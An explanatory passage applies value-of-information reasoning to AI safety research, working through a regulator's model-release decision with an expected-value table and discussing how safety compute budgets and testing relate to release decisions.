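Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that has a 5% chance of being unsafe. Releasing a safe model is worth $10 billion, and releasing an unsafe one costs $100 billion. Without research, the regulator should allow the release, because its expected value is $4.5 billion. Each study costs $500 million, has an independent 80% chance of exposing an unsafe model, and never raises a false alarm:

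| Studies | Expected value of the best decision | Added by the last study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.5B | – |
| 1 | $8.5B | $4.0B |
| 2 | $9.3B | $0.8B |
| 3 | $9.46B | $0.16B |

The regulator should pay for two studies and stop. If both find nothing, there is still about a 1 in 500 chance that the model is unsafe, but a third study would cost more than it is worth.

If releasing an unsafe model would cost $10 trillion, the regulator should block the release unless research gives a very good reason to allow it. One or two clean studies aren't enough, so the first study is worthless on its own. Three would justify a release, and planning all three raises the expected value of the decision from zero to $5.5 billion. The rule therefore has to apply to whole research programmes, or people may stop just before the findings become useful.

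In a similar example from Gan's model, a regulator must choose fixed shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. With a limit of 11.5% on customers' losses and all freed compute going to customers after the 18 months, the best rule leaves the chance of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than a fully informed choice would. Finding out whether safety research also speeds up capability would eliminate that worst-case gap, while finding out whether it is unusually unproductive wouldn't reduce it. The result covers only 13 possible technologies and assumes that the answers are free and certain, but it shows that two questions about the same subject can differ greatly in value.

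The rule can therefore call for more or less spending than a fixed target. A company could put 25% of its compute into safety and still lack the one test that would stop a dangerous release. Or 2% could be enough, for example if a test that needs little compute reliably settled whether to release a model. If managers would release the model whatever the researchers found, more testing would not improve that decision, even if the risk were high and the safety budget small. It would then be more useful to spend the money on giving someone the authority to stop the release.

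The rule applies less well to research that produces a new safeguard, since a better way of containing an AI agent can lower the risk without changing anyone's decision about whether to release the agent. The value of more funding for that work still depends on how much risk the next dollar removes.
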